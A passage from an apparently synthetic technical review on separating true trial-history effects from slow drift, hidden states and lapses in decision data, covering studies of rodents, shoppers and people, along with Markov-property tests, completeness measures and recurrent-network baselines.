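The assumed duration of the drift also affects the estimates. In data from 20 people with 2,790 trials each, Vloeberghs and colleagues estimated values of a between 0.81 and 0.96, so a fluctuation halves in about 3 to 17 trials. Some earlier work had fixed a at 0.9995, a half-life of nearly 1,400 trials. When the team simulated data with the values estimated from the 20 people, fixing a at 0.9995 gave poorer estimates of both the parameters and the drift. A fluctuation that halves in three trials is fast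 enough that an analyst could easily mistake it for the effect of the last few choices.

### Comparing the trials before and after an event

In *Reinforcement biases subsequent perceptual decisions when confidence is low*, Lak, Hueske and colleagues (2020) proposed a check that needs no model of the drift. They had found that rats judging odour mixtures tended to repeat a rewarded choice, mainly when the rewarded trial had been difficult. Reinforcement learning can explain this, because a reward is more surprising after an uncertain decision, so the rat learns more from it. They found the same pattern in six datasets from four laboratories, covering mice, rats and humans.

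Drift in the animal's criterion can produce this pattern without any learning. An animal usually gets an easy stimulus right wherever its criterion is, but it gets a hard one right more often when the criterion already favours the correct side. Selecting hard trials with correct answers therefore selects trials on which the animal was already biased towards that side, and the bias persists into the next trial.

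A reward cannot influence a choice made before it, but a slow drift should affect the trials just before and just after the reward about equally. To remove the effect of drift, Lak and colleagues subtracted the bias one trial before each rewarded choice from the bias one trial after it. This reduced the difference between hard and easy trials but did not eliminate it (p = 0.003).

This subtraction gives zero for both foragers. In any record with two kinds of visit, changes from port to home alternate with changes from home to port, so their numbers differ by at most one. Apart from the ends of the record, a visit to the port is therefore as likely to follow another port visit as to precede one. The forager with the habit repeats itself with probability 0.662 whether the analyst looks forwards or backwards, so the subtraction removes a real effect of the past as completely as it removes the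 effect of the weather.

Sorting trials by stimulus and outcome, as Lak and colleagues did, breaks this symmetry, so some real effects remain after the correction. To see which ones, Gupta and Brody (2022), in *Limitations of a proposed correction for slow drifts in decision criterion*, simulated agents with four strategies. They applied the correction to choices made without any drift, so it should have changed nothing.

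| True strategy | Strategy after the correction |
|---|---|
| Repeat after a win, switch after a loss | The same |
| Repeat after a win, no effect of a loss | Repeat after a win, switch after a loss |
| Repeat after a win or a loss | Repeat after a win, switch after a loss |
| Switch after a win or a loss | Switch after a win, repeat after a loss |

In the second row, losses have no effect on the next choice. But the agent wins more often than it loses, so its choices, including those that end in a loss, tend to repeat the one before. The correction treats this repetition as drift and subtracts it from the true effect of zero, which leaves an apparent tendency to switch.

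The first strategy survives the correction because an agent that repeats after wins and switches after losses always leans towards the side of the last stimulus, whichever side it chose. The sides are random, so once the analyst accounts for that stimulus, the agent's last choice gives no further information about its next one, and there is nothing to subtract.

The failures affect published conclusions. The International Brain Laboratory, a consortium that trains mice on a shared visual task, reported that its mice repeated choices after both wins and losses, but that the correction revealed a strategy of repeating after wins and switching after losses. According to the third row of the table, the correction would turn the first pattern into the second even if the criterion never moved. The correction also made nearly all of 19 rats look alike, although their responses to wins and losses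 differed widely.

Gupta and Brody recommend fitting the drift and the effects of wins and losses together. In simulations, this joint fit recovered the true strategies with as few as 1,000 trials, as long as the drift's random steps were smaller than the noise in perception. It also preserved the differences between the 19 rats. Like the later hierarchical model, the joint fit relies on assumptions about the form of the drift and of the history effects.

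The subtraction is still useful in a more limited way. In simulations where only the criterion drifted, it correctly returned no effect, so the remainder in Lak and colleagues' rats is evidence that drift is not the whole explanation. The remainder doesn't measure the size or form of the real influence, and a remainder of zero would not have ruled it out.

Random stimuli allow a cleaner test because they are independent of drift. If the side of the last stimulus predicts the next choice, something about the last trial must have affected the animal. The analyst has to average over correct and incorrect trials, because on correct trials the stimulus side matches the animal's choice, which can depend on drift.

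### What causes lapses?

A lapse is an error on a trial with strong evidence for the right answer. Lapses can make up 10–20% of trials in rodent experiments. The classic model assumes that the animal ignores the stimulus with the same probability on every trial, regardless of what happened on earlier trials.

Ashwood, Roy and colleagues replaced the coin toss with a hidden Markov model in *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making* (2022). In each hidden state, a logistic regression (a type of generalised linear model, hence the name GLM-HMM) predicts the choice from the stimulus, a constant bias, the previous choice and the side of the previous stimulus. The team fitted this model to 37 mice from the International Brain Laboratory. They used only the opening 90 trials of every session, in which left and right stimuli were equally probable.

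A model with three states predicted held-out choices better than the classic lapse model in all 37 mice. Most mice had one "engaged" state, in which they relied on the stimulus, and two states biased to the left or right. One example mouse spent 69% of its trials in the engaged state and was right on 90% of them, against about 60% in the biased states. Its probability of staying in the same state from one trial to the next was between 0.94 and 0.98, so a state lasted about 17 to 50 trials on average. The mouse changed state within 71% of its sessions, so the states were not simply good and bad days. The fit improved slightly with four and five states, but Ashwood and colleagues focused on the three-state model because it was simpler to interpret.

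Gupta, DePasquale and colleagues (2024), in *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses*, explain some of the same errors by the effects of earlier trials. Their 152 rats heard two streams of clicks and had to go to the side with more clicks. In the model, a running total of evidence moves towards one of two bounds, and the animal chooses the side whose bound it reaches first. Past wins and losses on each side set the starting point, with older trials counting for less. The probability of choosing the right-hand side is

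P(right) = (1 − exp(−2μ(B+I)/σ²)) / (1 − exp(−4μB/σ²))

where μ is the strength of the evidence for the right, B the distance from the middle to each bound, I the starting point and σ² the noise.

Let B and σ² be 1, and let strong evidence for the right have μ = 2. An animal that starts in the middle makes an error on 1.8% of such trials. If past trials have moved the starting point halfway to the left bound, the error rate is 13.5%, and if they have moved it halfway to the right bound, it is 0.2%. The animal uses the stimulus on every trial, but an analyst who ignores the past and averages the two shifted cases sees 6.9% errors and may conclude that the animal sometimes ignores the stimulus.

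Adding the history-dependent starting point improved the fit (by BIC) in 147 of the 152 rats, but trial history affected only 17% of lapses on average (standard deviation 12 percentage points across rats). The rest could be failures of attention, slips of movement or deliberate exploration. A variant in which inattentive rats chose the side favoured by trial history fitted about as well as the main version, in which lapses were slips unrelated to history.

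The two results are largely compatible. Ashwood and colleagues rejected lapses that occur independently of one another, and Gupta and colleagues rejected a starting point that ignores the past. Neither comparison directly tests persistent states against a history-dependent starting point. Gupta and colleagues suggest that large changes in the starting point could produce biased runs like those in the mice. For such runs to last dozens of trials, the influence of each past trial would have to fade slowly or new outcomes would have to keep renewing it. In the example mouse, choices in the biased states depended fairly strongly on the previous choice and reward, so the past acts on behaviour in the hidden-state model too.

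Testing the animal with very strong evidence is one way to help separate the two readings. If μ doubles to 4 in the example above, the average error rate falls from 6.9% to 0.9%, because strong evidence overcomes a bad starting point. A disengaged animal would keep making mistakes even then.

Another test uses a single surprising trial during a run of left-biased choices. Suppose a strong stimulus on the right leads the animal to go right and win. If the animal's starting point depends on recent outcomes, it should move to the right at once, whereas a hidden state that does not depend on outcomes should continue as before. The experimenter chose the stimulus at random, so its arrival during the run is unrelated to whether the run was about to end.

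Reaction times provide a third source of evidence. Gupta and colleagues trained six more rats on a version of the task that let them respond whenever they were ready. Their model predicts that errors will be faster than correct responses, because the total reaches the nearer bound sooner, and the rats showed this pattern. They also responded faster when the stimulus favoured the side that had just been rewarded, and their tendency to repeat was strongest in fast responses and disappeared in slow ones. Disengagement might also produce fast errors, but it is less obvious why it would make the influence of the last reward fade as a rat took longer to decide. The reaction times therefore support an effect of history on the starting point in these rats, though they don't rule out periods of disengagement as well.

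### Loyal shoppers and temporary discounts

Economists met the same problem in records of employment and shopping. People who were unemployed last year are more likely than others to be unemployed this year. Unemployment itself may reduce their chance of finding work, or some people may be persistently less likely to be hired. James Heckman's *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (1981) calls the dependence true if the past outcome affects the present one. It is spurious if the two are correlated only because of lasting differences between people or slowly changing influences. "State" here means the person's own previous outcome.

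Differences between shoppers can look like brand loyalty even when no purchase affects the next. Suppose shoppers choose between brands A and B every week, half of them choosing A with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. Over the whole group, a shopper who has just bought A buys it again with probability 0.68, while one who has just bought B switches to A with probability 0.32. Shoppers whose tastes drifted slowly would produce a similar pattern.

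Now suppose that A has a discount so large that 95% of both groups buy it. The purchase gives no information about which group a shopper belongs to, so when the price returns to normal, those who bought A buy it again with probability 0.5. If buying a brand made people loyal to it, and everyone repeated their last purchase with probability 0.68, that probability would still be 0.68 after the discount. Fewer people respond to real discounts, so the difference is smaller but in the same direction.

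Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010), in *State Dependence and Alternative Explanations for Consumer Inertia*, used discounts in this way to study household purchases of margarine and orange juice. They concluded that past purchases affect later ones, even after accounting for differences between households and persistent tastes. They argued that loyalty explained this effect better than the cost of searching for alternatives or learning about the brands.

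The discount acts as an accidental change to the shopper's past purchases. It must be unrelated to the shopper's later tastes, a condition that fails if shops discount a product just before demand for it rises. For the forager, the equivalent would be a branch that happens to block one arm for a single trip. Experimenters can also force the choice.

If a chance discount changes a shopper's later behaviour, drift and open-loop switching cannot be the whole explanation. A shopper who stays loyal to the brand may find repetition rewarding (a non-Markovian reward), may have learnt something about the brand (a richer state in memory), or may have formed a habit (a bare history-dependent policy). The discount alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

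### Testing the Markov property

The foragers' visits also allow a formal test of whether the present contains everything relevant from the past. Predict the next visit from the current one, and then predict the previous visit from the current one. Each prediction leaves an error. If only the current visit matters, the two errors are unrelated and their product averages zero. That is the case for the forager with the one-visit habit. For the weather-driven forager, with visits coded as before, the average product is

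0.6 × 0.6 × 0.9² − 0.324² ≈ 0.19

With 500 trips the standard error is about 0.04, so the analyst would very probably detect the difference.

Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, extended this idea to states with many continuous variables. Their null hypothesis is that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The test proceeds as follows:

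1. Replace each state by a set of waves, exp(iμᵀS), with randomly drawn frequencies μ. The averages of such waves determine a whole probability distribution, so the test can detect dependence that a simple correlation would miss.
2. Train one predictor to forecast the waves of the next state from the current state and action, and another to work backwards to the waves of the previous state and action. Shi and colleagues used random forests, which average many decision trees, and always computed the errors on trajectories that the predictors had not been trained on.
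3. Multiply the forward errors by the backward errors and average over the record. Repeat this with longer gaps between the two.
4. Take the largest of these averages, scaled for the amount of data, and compare it with a threshold obtained by simulating how large it would be by chance.

Under the null hypothesis and the test's conditions, the expected product is zero if either predictor is correct, so moderate errors in both have a limited effect on the result.

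A second procedure estimates how much of the past matters. The analyst tests the Markov property with the current observation alone as the state, then adds the previous observation and action, then the pair before that, and stops when the test no longer rejects. If the test still rejects at the longest history considered, the analyst concludes that there is a hidden state.

Shi and colleagues applied this to hourly records of blood glucose, meals, exercise and insulin from six people with type 1 diabetes over eight weeks. The p-values for one, two, three and four hours of history were 0, 0, 0.001 and 0.068. At their threshold of 0.01, they concluded that four hours were enough. But the last p-value shows only that the test didn't reject four hours, and at a threshold of 0.1 it would have. The method also assumes that the six records are independent examples of the same process. If the patients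 differ, each person's past helps to identify them, and so helps to predict their future even if nothing in that past had a lasting effect.

In one of the team's simulations, a tiger sits behind one of two doors, and a listener hears it on the correct side 70% of the time. No sound affects any later sound, but earlier sounds help predict the next one because the tiger stays where it is. With 20 time steps per game and a significance level of 0.1, the test rejected the Markov property in well over half of the simulations in nearly all settings. Adding the tiger's true position to the state brought the rejection rate down to about its expected level. So the test can reject the Markov property when past observations help predict later ones without influencing them.

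The order at which the procedure stops is similarly ambiguous. With a hidden state, each additional past observation improves prediction a little, but the test becomes less likely to detect the improvement as the history gets longer. If the record is short, a hidden state can therefore look like a memory of a few steps. The opposite error occurs when memory extends beyond the maximum order considered, because it then looks like a hidden state.

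To apply the test to a demonstrator such as an animal, the analyst has to replace the next state with the animal's choice, as in the forager example. Shi and colleagues test how the environment responds, and they assume that actions depend only on the current state, but whether an animal's actions do so is the question here. In a maze, the current node and the chosen corridor also fix the next node, so the environment passes the test however the animal chooses.

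The same rule may not apply throughout the record. A process is stationary if the probabilities for any run of trials are the same wherever in the record the run starts. *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tests for stationarity in windows that reach progressively further back from the end of the record, and uses the first window where stationarity is rejected to locate the most recent change. In simulations with a true change at time 50, the estimates clustered there when the change was abrupt, and the test became more powerful as the window included more data from before the change.

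Such a test could detect the learning of the mice in the labyrinth during the first hour. It cannot rule out switching, because a hidden mode that changes with fixed probabilities is stationary over a long record. In a short record, a single long-lasting mode could lead the test to reject stationarity.

| Result | What it rejects | What it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| The last choice predicts the next | One fixed rule without memory for all animals | Every account with memory, a persistent hidden state, lasting differences between animals |
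| Earlier choices still help when the last is known | Any account in which only the last visit matters | Open-loop switching with lapses, unrecorded variables in the world or body, longer habits, larger reward machines, differences between animals |
| The rule changes during the record | One stationary rule for the whole record | Learning, gradual changes in the body, modes that last for much of the record |
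| An accidental change in the past alters later choices | Drift, open-loop switching or differences between animals as the whole explanation | Closed-loop switching, a world or memory altered by the agent, non-Markovian rewards, habits |

### Measurements outside the choices

Reaction times, pupil size and neural activity can provide evidence that choices alone cannot. Under a history-dependent policy, the record of past observations and actions contains everything that helps to predict the next choice. If a measurement taken before the trial improves the forecast even when the full record is known, then behaviour does not follow such a policy.

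For the weather-driven forager, a thermometer would be such a measurement. An analyst who knows the weather can predict this forager's visits with an average log probability of −0.50. Predicting from the last two visits gives −0.62, and even the entire record of visits does not quite reach −0.50, because the weather may have changed since the last trip. For the forager with the habit, the thermometer does not improve the predictions.

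Laboratory recordings have begun to provide such measurements. In one task, rats chose between two ports. Each choice usually led to a particular one of two further ports, and which of these was better changed without warning. Researchers fitted a model with three hidden states to the choices of 20 rats, and each state weighted strategies such as planning and repetition differently. The rats started the next trial sooner in the state with the most weight on planning for reward than in the state that tended to come late in the session. This difference remained after the researchers controlled for a smooth trend over time, but the states explained only about 2% of the variance left by the other factors, while time explained 12%.

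In four rats with recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region that helps to track the value of outcomes, neurons also represented the expected outcome most strongly in the planning state. The researchers inferred the states without using the reaction times or the neural data, so the match suggests that the states reflect more than chance patterns in the choices. It is weaker evidence that the states persist independently of the past. A run of recent rewards could affect the choices, the time before the next trial and the neurons together, and the inferred state would then summarise the recent past. To pass the thermometer test, the neural activity would have to improve a forecast of the next choice that already takes those rewards into account.

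*Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* links changes in mice's performance to their bodily state. The mice stood on a running wheel and judged sounds or images, but could decline to respond. The experimenters left about five seconds between trials to keep the arousal caused by one trial from affecting the next. Without the gap, arousal before a trial might reflect the last outcome. The gap cannot remove slower effects, such as the satiety that builds up over many rewards, so the analyst would still need to include earlier rewards in the forecast.

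Even a successful thermometer test doesn't establish what kind of hidden variable is involved. Arousal might change what a mouse wants, as in a switching reward, or it might change how well the mouse sees, as part of a richer state with the same reward throughout. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* describes work with the GLM-HMM showing that mice use distinct neural circuits in different states, which narrows this down somewhat. We would expect distinct circuits if the animal changed its strategy, but a change of strategy doesn't require a change in reward.

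Drift and history can also act in the same animal. Vloeberghs and colleagues describe a study by Mochol and colleagues in which monkeys' decisions were influenced by a fast bias from the previous response and reward and a slow bias that extended over about 130 trials. The prefrontal cortex carried signals for both. If a model of those monkeys' choices included only a drifting state, the effect of the last reward would appear as noise, and if it included only the last trial's effects, part of the slow bias would be attributed to that trial.

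## Recurrent networks as a yardstick for latent-state models

If a model of those monkeys leaves out the slow bias, its score alone won't show this, because a low score could also mean that the animal is hard to predict. To distinguish the two, many researchers train a recurrent neural network on the same choices. The network makes few assumptions about what drives the behaviour, so its held-out score roughly indicates how well anyone could predict the animal from the record.

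### A learned summary of the past

A recurrent network carries a list of numbers, m, from trial to trial as its summary of the past. After each trial it updates the summary and turns it into choice probabilities:

m_t = F(m_(t−1), a_(t−1), o_(t−1))

P(a_t) = exp(w_a · m_t) / Σ exp(w_a′ · m_t), summed over all actions a′

Here a_(t−1) is the last choice and o_(t−1) is what followed it, such as water or no water. In a maze, the current node would also be an input. Training adjusts the function F and the output weights w to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The result is a very flexible history-dependent policy with no rewards or modes.

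A recurrent network needs to carry only one number, m, to model a forager whose choices depend only on the last place it visited. If m is +1 after the port and −1 after home, and the log odds of going home are m · ln 9, the network alternates nine times in ten. For an animal with a longer memory, the network can learn a summary of the past that fades slowly or keeps a count.

The summary m_t doesn't include the choice the network has to predict, so the score measures how well the network forecasts. PRISM's recurrent network is not a baseline of this kind, because it only sets the weights of the modes. Analysts also need separate data to choose the network's size and decide when to stop training. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) divided each dataset into ten blocks of consecutive trials. They tested on each block once,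 using the other nine to train the network and choose the settings.

In the long run, no forecast based on the record can score higher than the true probability of each choice given that record. The network's held-out score is therefore a lower bound on the best achievable score, apart from sampling error.

### Completeness

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, turned this comparison into a measure. The completeness of a theory is the share of the attainable improvement over a naive rule that the theory captures:

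completeness = (E_naive − E_theory) / (E_naive − E_best)

E is the expected prediction error on new data, such as squared error or negative log probability. E_best is the value of E for the best possible rule that uses the same inputs.

In one of their examples, 179 students stated the smallest sure payment that they would prefer to each of 50 lotteries. A naive rule that predicted the lottery's average payout had a squared error of 103.81. Cumulative prospect theory, a standard model of how people weigh risks, had an error of 67.38. To estimate the best possible error, Fudenberg and colleagues used a table that predicted the average answer to each lottery in the training data, which gave 65.58. The completeness of the theory is then

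(103.81 − 67.38) / (103.81 − 65.58) = 36.43 / 38.23 ≈ 95%

Nearly all of the error of 67.38 comes from students giving different answers to the same lottery, so no rule that ignores who is answering could do much better.

Another of their examples is closer to the forager. People typed strings of eight coin flips that were supposed to look random, and the models had to predict the eighth flip from the first seven. There are only 128 possible histories, so 21,975 strings were enough to fill a table of how often heads followed each one. The better of two published models captured 24% of the attainable improvement, so people's departures from randomness had much more structure than either model allowed for.

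Most animal records are too long for a table of every possible history. After 30 trips with two options each, there are more than a billion possible histories, and almost none will occur twice. A recurrent network can replace the table because it treats similar histories alike, but it may predict less accurately than the best possible rule. If so, the denominator of the completeness ratio is too small, and the theory looks more complete than it is.

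This measure would help interpret the labyrinth scores. S-2 improved on a single reward by 0.14 nats per choice. That would be 82% of the network's gain if a well-trained network improved on the single reward by 0.17 nats, but only a third if the network improved on it by 0.42.

A theory can be nearly complete and still be wrong. For the open-loop forager with 2% lapses, a coin toss scores −0.693, the rule that only the last visit matters scores −0.325, and the true model scores −0.316. The last-visit rule is therefore about 98% complete, even though this forager's motive flips regardless of what it visits. Completeness also depends on the situations in the data. Fudenberg and colleagues found that a model of how people play unfamiliar games was 68% complete for one set of games and 97% complete for another, in which one action was clearly the best reply to random play.

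A theory can also be complete because it is flexible enough to fit any data. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore pairs completeness with restrictiveness, which *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes as a test of how well a model can approximate synthetic datasets. A restrictive model approximates most of them poorly. A reward that may depend on the whole history in any way would be fully complete for every animal but would not be restrictive at all. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) combines both concerns in a single score for the whole distribution of prediction rules that a theory allows, so a theory with many badly fitting parameter settings scores lower. The marginal likelihood penalises flexibility for much the same reason.

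### When the network wins

If a recurrent network clearly predicts the same held-out choices better than a latent-state model, the fitted model has missed something. The animal may have a longer memory than the model allows, but there are several other possible explanations.

The latent-state model may even be correct but badly fitted. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025) had Qwen and Llama language models predict the next item in sequences generated by hidden Markov models, using only the sequence so far and no further training. The language models predicted better than hidden Markov models fitted to the same sequences by EM, even though EM started with the correct number of states. EM often converged slowly or settled on a poor solution. A general-purpose predictor can therefore beat a fitted latent-state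 model even when the data came from that kind of model.

A large study of exploration suggests that the network may also be better at handling differences between individuals. Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, combined data from 1,392 people who played 169,376 short games with two slot machines. The experimenter dictated the first four plays of each game, and the player then had either one free choice or six. With six, trying the less familiar machine can help with later choices, and people's first free choice is more variable. The standard logistic model predicts that first choice from the machines' average payouts so far, a bonus for the less familiar machine and a preference for one side. It treats the remaining variability as noise, and Luo and colleagues asked whether networks could find a pattern in it.

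Pseudo-R² measures fit as the proportion by which a model reduces the average negative log-likelihood of a constant guess. The logistic model scored 0.22, and seven kinds of network scored between 0.31 and 0.39. The logistic model is therefore at most 56% complete (0.22/0.39), taking the constant guess as the naive rule and the best network as the limit.

Recurrence was not the reason. A feed-forward network, which received all four dictated plays at once and had no memory from one step to the next, scored 0.36. A plain recurrent network scored 0.34. The accuracies give a better idea of where the gain came from:

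| Models | One free choice, logistic | One free choice, networks | Six free choices, logistic | Six free choices, networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's identity unknown | 80.7% | 81.1% | 73.2% | 73.1% |
| Player's identity known | 79.9% | 81.9% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| First game only | 88.1% | 82.8% | 76.7% | 75.3% |

The networks were more accurate than the logistic model only when they were given the player's identity, and the pseudo-R² comparison used those versions. Fitting the logistic model to each person separately improved it little, probably because each fit had only about 49 training games per condition. Fits to so few games often produce overconfident probabilities, which lower the likelihood much more than the accuracy. A logistic model that shared information across people might therefore close part of the gap without any new theory of exploration.

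A useful check is to retrain the network on less history. If a version that receives only the current situation predicts behaviour as well as the full network, the latent model's problem isn't a lack of memory. If it predicts worse, the past helps predict the animal's behaviour but doesn't necessarily influence it.

### Is the rest random?

Luo and colleagues were mainly interested in the choices that even the networks couldn't predict. If the extra variability before six free choices followed a pattern too complex for the logistic model to capture, the difference in accuracy between the two conditions should have been smaller for the networks. With the player's identity known, the difference was 6.1 percentage points for the logistic model and 6.0 for the networks. Within the longer games, choices also became more predictable as fewer plays remained, which one would expect if people vary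 their choices to explore.

The abstract concludes that random exploration "truly is substantially random". According to the discussion, however, the remaining difference does not by itself establish irreducible randomness, since gaze, fidgeting, attention, arousal or boredom could influence choices without appearing in the data. The results support only this weaker claim, because part of the effect of an unrecorded influence, such as the weather for the weather-driven forager, is indistinguishable from noise for any network.

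The test for effects of earlier games was also narrow, because it covered only the plays that the experimenter had dictated. Luo and colleagues let some networks carry their summary of these plays from one game to the next, and these networks gave the old summary a low weight. If a player tended to repeat their own last free choice, these networks too would have treated that tendency as randomness, because they never received the free choices as input.

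### When the scores tie

When a latent-state model predicts behaviour as well as a well-trained recurrent network, a more complicated model is unlikely to predict much better from the same inputs. The latent-state model is then an adequate predictor of that behavioural record, but its accuracy is weak evidence that its hidden variables exist, because every equivalent model would match the network too.

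A tie is also less informative if the network predicts poorly. Fudenberg and colleagues checked their tables against a second learning method, which came close but did slightly worse. An analyst can similarly train networks of different sizes and types. If their scores agree, they are more likely to be near the best achievable score, though all the networks could miss the same pattern.

### When the network loses

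A recurrent network that scores below a simple latent-state model has usually been trained on too little data. Ji-An and colleagues compared recurrent networks with more than 30 established models of learning in animals that chose between two options for rewards. Networks of one or two units had 40 to 80 parameters, while the established models had 2 to 10. The networks needed between 500 and 3,000 trials per animal to predict better than the established models, and their performance fell quickly with fewer trials.

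Using data from other animals reduces the number of trials needed from each one. The team trained a large network on all the animals, with each animal's identity as an input, and then trained a very small network for each animal to reproduce the large network's probabilities. A probability of 0.8 gives the small network more information than a single left or right choice does. For a representative mouse, 350 trials were enough to beat the best established model, compared with 3,000 before. However, the small network may reproduce habits that are typical of the group but not of that mouse.

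The last row of the accuracy table probably shows the effect of having little human data. This analysis used only each player's first game, which left about 1,100 games for training and 140 for testing. The networks were less accurate than the logistic model in both conditions. The difference between conditions was smaller in this analysis, and Luo and colleagues suggest this means the networks recovered some structure. But the difference shrank because the networks' accuracy fell most in the easier condition, and with so few test games it could also be chance.

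Language models avoid the need for training, but they can still perform worse for other reasons. Dai and colleagues tested them on 234 different hidden Markov models, with sequences of up to 2,048 items. They compared the language models with the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the most probable sequence of hidden states, and gave the algorithm the true parameters. They call this the theoretical optimum, although strictly the best forecast comes from filtering with the true parameters. The language models came close to this reference when the sequences were fairly regular and the hidden state changed often. When outputs were noisy or the hidden state changed slowly, they needed much longer sequences or never matched it. This is a problem for studying motives, because a motive that lasts for dozens of choices is a slowly changing hidden state.

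The results on animal data were mixed. For seven mice from the International Brain Laboratory, a language model given more than 1,000 trials predicted 86.2% of choices, against 82.2% for the GLM-HMM. The 82.2% appears to be the average from the original study of 37 mice, so some of the difference may come from which mice were included. In a second task, rats chose between two options whose chances of reward drifted independently, with no cue to which was better. The language model improved only slightly with more trials and fell well short of a specialised model that an automated search had found for this dataset.

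Dai and colleagues suggest using such learning curves to judge whether behaviour is predictable, since a flat curve may indicate high randomness or a slowly changing hidden state. This is risky, because in their own rat data the curve was nearly flat, yet the specialised model predicted the behaviour a good deal better. A newer language model might do better on these rats, but a low score from any single network would still be weak evidence that an animal's behaviour is random.

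### Discrete modes in a continuous network

A recurrent network summarises the past in continuous numbers, but it can still predict the behaviour of an animal that switches between discrete modes, so its success doesn't show that the animal lacks them. For a forager with two modes, the true switching model makes its predictions by tracking the probability that the forager is in water mode, which is also a continuous number. A network that learned to update this probability in the same way would predict just as well.

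Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, studied the harder problem of generating the behaviour. They trained networks of 50 to 200 units to turn random noise into sequences with the same statistics as a hidden Markov model's. The target models had two to five hidden states, arranged in a chain, in a ring or with every state connected to every other. The trained networks matched the frequency of each output, the probabilities of one output following another, and how often the output changed. Matching these average statistics doesn't guarantee that every individual sequence has the right probability.

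When the team switched off the noise, a network's activity always settled at a single point. They had expected that a network might have one resting point for each hidden state and jump between them. With the noise on, the activity moved round closed loops, lingering in slow regions that each favoured one output and crossing quickly from one region to the next.

In the network trained on two hidden states, Torre and colleagues traced the crossings to particular units. Two large groups of units accumulated the noise, and each group drove three "kick neurons". These stayed silent until the accumulated input reached a threshold, then pushed the network's activity out of its slow region. When the team silenced the kick neurons, or cut off the noise that drove them, the network stayed in one region. When they doubled the kick neurons' activity, the network overshot the next region. Changing other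 units did not disrupt the switching.

Discrete states generated the data in this experiment, and continuous networks reproduced them. A network's success in reproducing an animal's behaviour is therefore not evidence for or against modes. The number of slow regions in a network is also a poor guide to the number of hidden states. For the chain-shaped models, going from two states to five added no slow regions. The networks represented the intermediate states by changing how the position on the loop determined the output.

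### Networks and controllers small enough to read

To avoid the usual objection that nobody can say what a network has learned, Ji-An and colleagues used networks of only one to four units for the animals. In every animal dataset, the best of these networks predicted behaviour better than all the established models, and networks with more units did no better. Two units worked best for groups of monkeys and rats in two of the tasks, and four units worked best for mice in the most complicated task. The best networks for people, who faced more complex tasks, had 5 to 20 units.

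With one unit, the summary amounts to the current log odds of choosing the first option. One can plot how the log odds change, with a separate curve for each combination of choice and outcome, and these curves differ between theories. In one standard reinforcement-learning model, a series of unrewarded choices moves the animal towards indifference. In a Bayesian model of two options that swap places, a missing reward on one side counts as evidence for the other, so the animal comes to prefer the other side. A one-unit network fitted to one monkey drifted towards indifference, as in the reinforcement-learning model. But its learning rate varied with the strength of the monkey's existing preference, a dependence that none of the established models included.

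In a two-unit network, the value of the chosen option moved towards the value of the other option after an unrewarded choice, whereas in a standard model it would move towards zero. The team added this rule to a reinforcement-learning model, which then predicted almost as well as the network. When a network predicts better than a model, perhaps the best use of that result is to identify which part of the theory to change and then test the change on held-out data.

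A finite-state controller is simpler still, because its summary can take only a few values. It chooses an action with probability π(a|m) and then moves to a new internal state with probability g(m′|m,a,o), where o is the outcome. *Decoding behavior with minimal and interpretable agent models* fitted controllers to the mice with two water ports, using 126 trajectories for fitting and 33 for validation. With two internal states, a controller adjusted at roughly the right speed after the ports swapped. With four, it closely reproduced how often the mice chose the better port and how often they changed ports, and adding more states helped little. Controllers fitted to rats that judged which side had produced more clicks needed four or five states, two of which only carried out the final move to the left or right.

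For the mice, the four states form a line. At one end the controller almost always goes left, at the other it almost always goes right, and in the two middle states it has a weaker preference for one side. Water moves the controller towards an end and a missing reward moves it towards the middle. The middle states therefore become active just after the ports swap.

The study also fitted several hidden Markov models, including the GLM-HMM, in which the animal's choice has no effect on the next hidden state. These models could not reproduce the mice's tendency to stay with a port. This makes sense, because a mouse can use water to decide where to go next only if it remembers which port it just visited. The result is evidence against those forms of open-loop switching in this task, but it does not rule out closed-loop switching, learned values or habit, because a controller can represent all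 of them.

### Comparing internal states across models

When two models are small enough to interpret, one can compare how they update their summaries as well as how well they predict. This can reveal differences that standard measures of behaviour miss. Ji-An and colleagues examined a recurrent-network agent that had learned to collect rewards in a two-stage task. Earlier researchers had concluded that such agents planned with a model of the task, based on how often they repeated a choice. But the plots of changing log odds looked much more like Bayesian inference about which outcome was currently better. The match was not exact, because the same log odds could lead to slightly different changes depending on the agent's history.

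The number of internal states is harder to interpret. A controller needed four states to model the mice with two ports, while one or two continuous units were enough for most animals in Ji-An and colleagues' simpler tasks. These findings are compatible, because four states in a line can approximate one continuous quantity, and the controller looks discrete because the method allows only discrete states. One continuous number can summarise either a drifting preference or the probability of being in one of two modes, so a one-unit network doesn't show whether an animal blends motives or switches between them.

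Different internal states can also produce exactly the same behaviour. In a network, one can often mix the units and adjust the weights to compensate without changing any prediction. The controller study similarly found that several controllers behaved identically for a simulated bacterium-like agent that chose its movements from its last two observations.

Even a readable model that predicts an agent's choices exactly may misdescribe what the agent stores. Another simulated agent in that study kept a running total of the digits it had seen, choosing one action when the total was even and the other when it was odd. A controller with three states predicted it perfectly, using one state for the first, random choice and the other two to record whether the total was even or odd. The controller did not represent the total itself, which could grow without limit, because the agent's choices depended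 only on whether it was even or odd.

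## Predicting behaviour in an altered environment

A controller can predict every recorded choice and still misdescribe what the demonstrator stores, because the record contains only the situations that one environment produces. Changing the environment produces new situations, in which accounts that previously predicted the same choices can predict different ones. The analyst can then compare these predictions with what the demonstrator does.

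### Fit, hold the reward fixed, solve again

A transfer test has four steps:

1. Fit each account to a record from the original environment, whose transition probabilities are P₁.
2. Fix the fitted reward r̂, along with the temperature α and the discount factor γ.
3. Put the transition probabilities P₂ of the altered environment into the soft update and solve it again. The resulting soft-optimal policy is the forecast.
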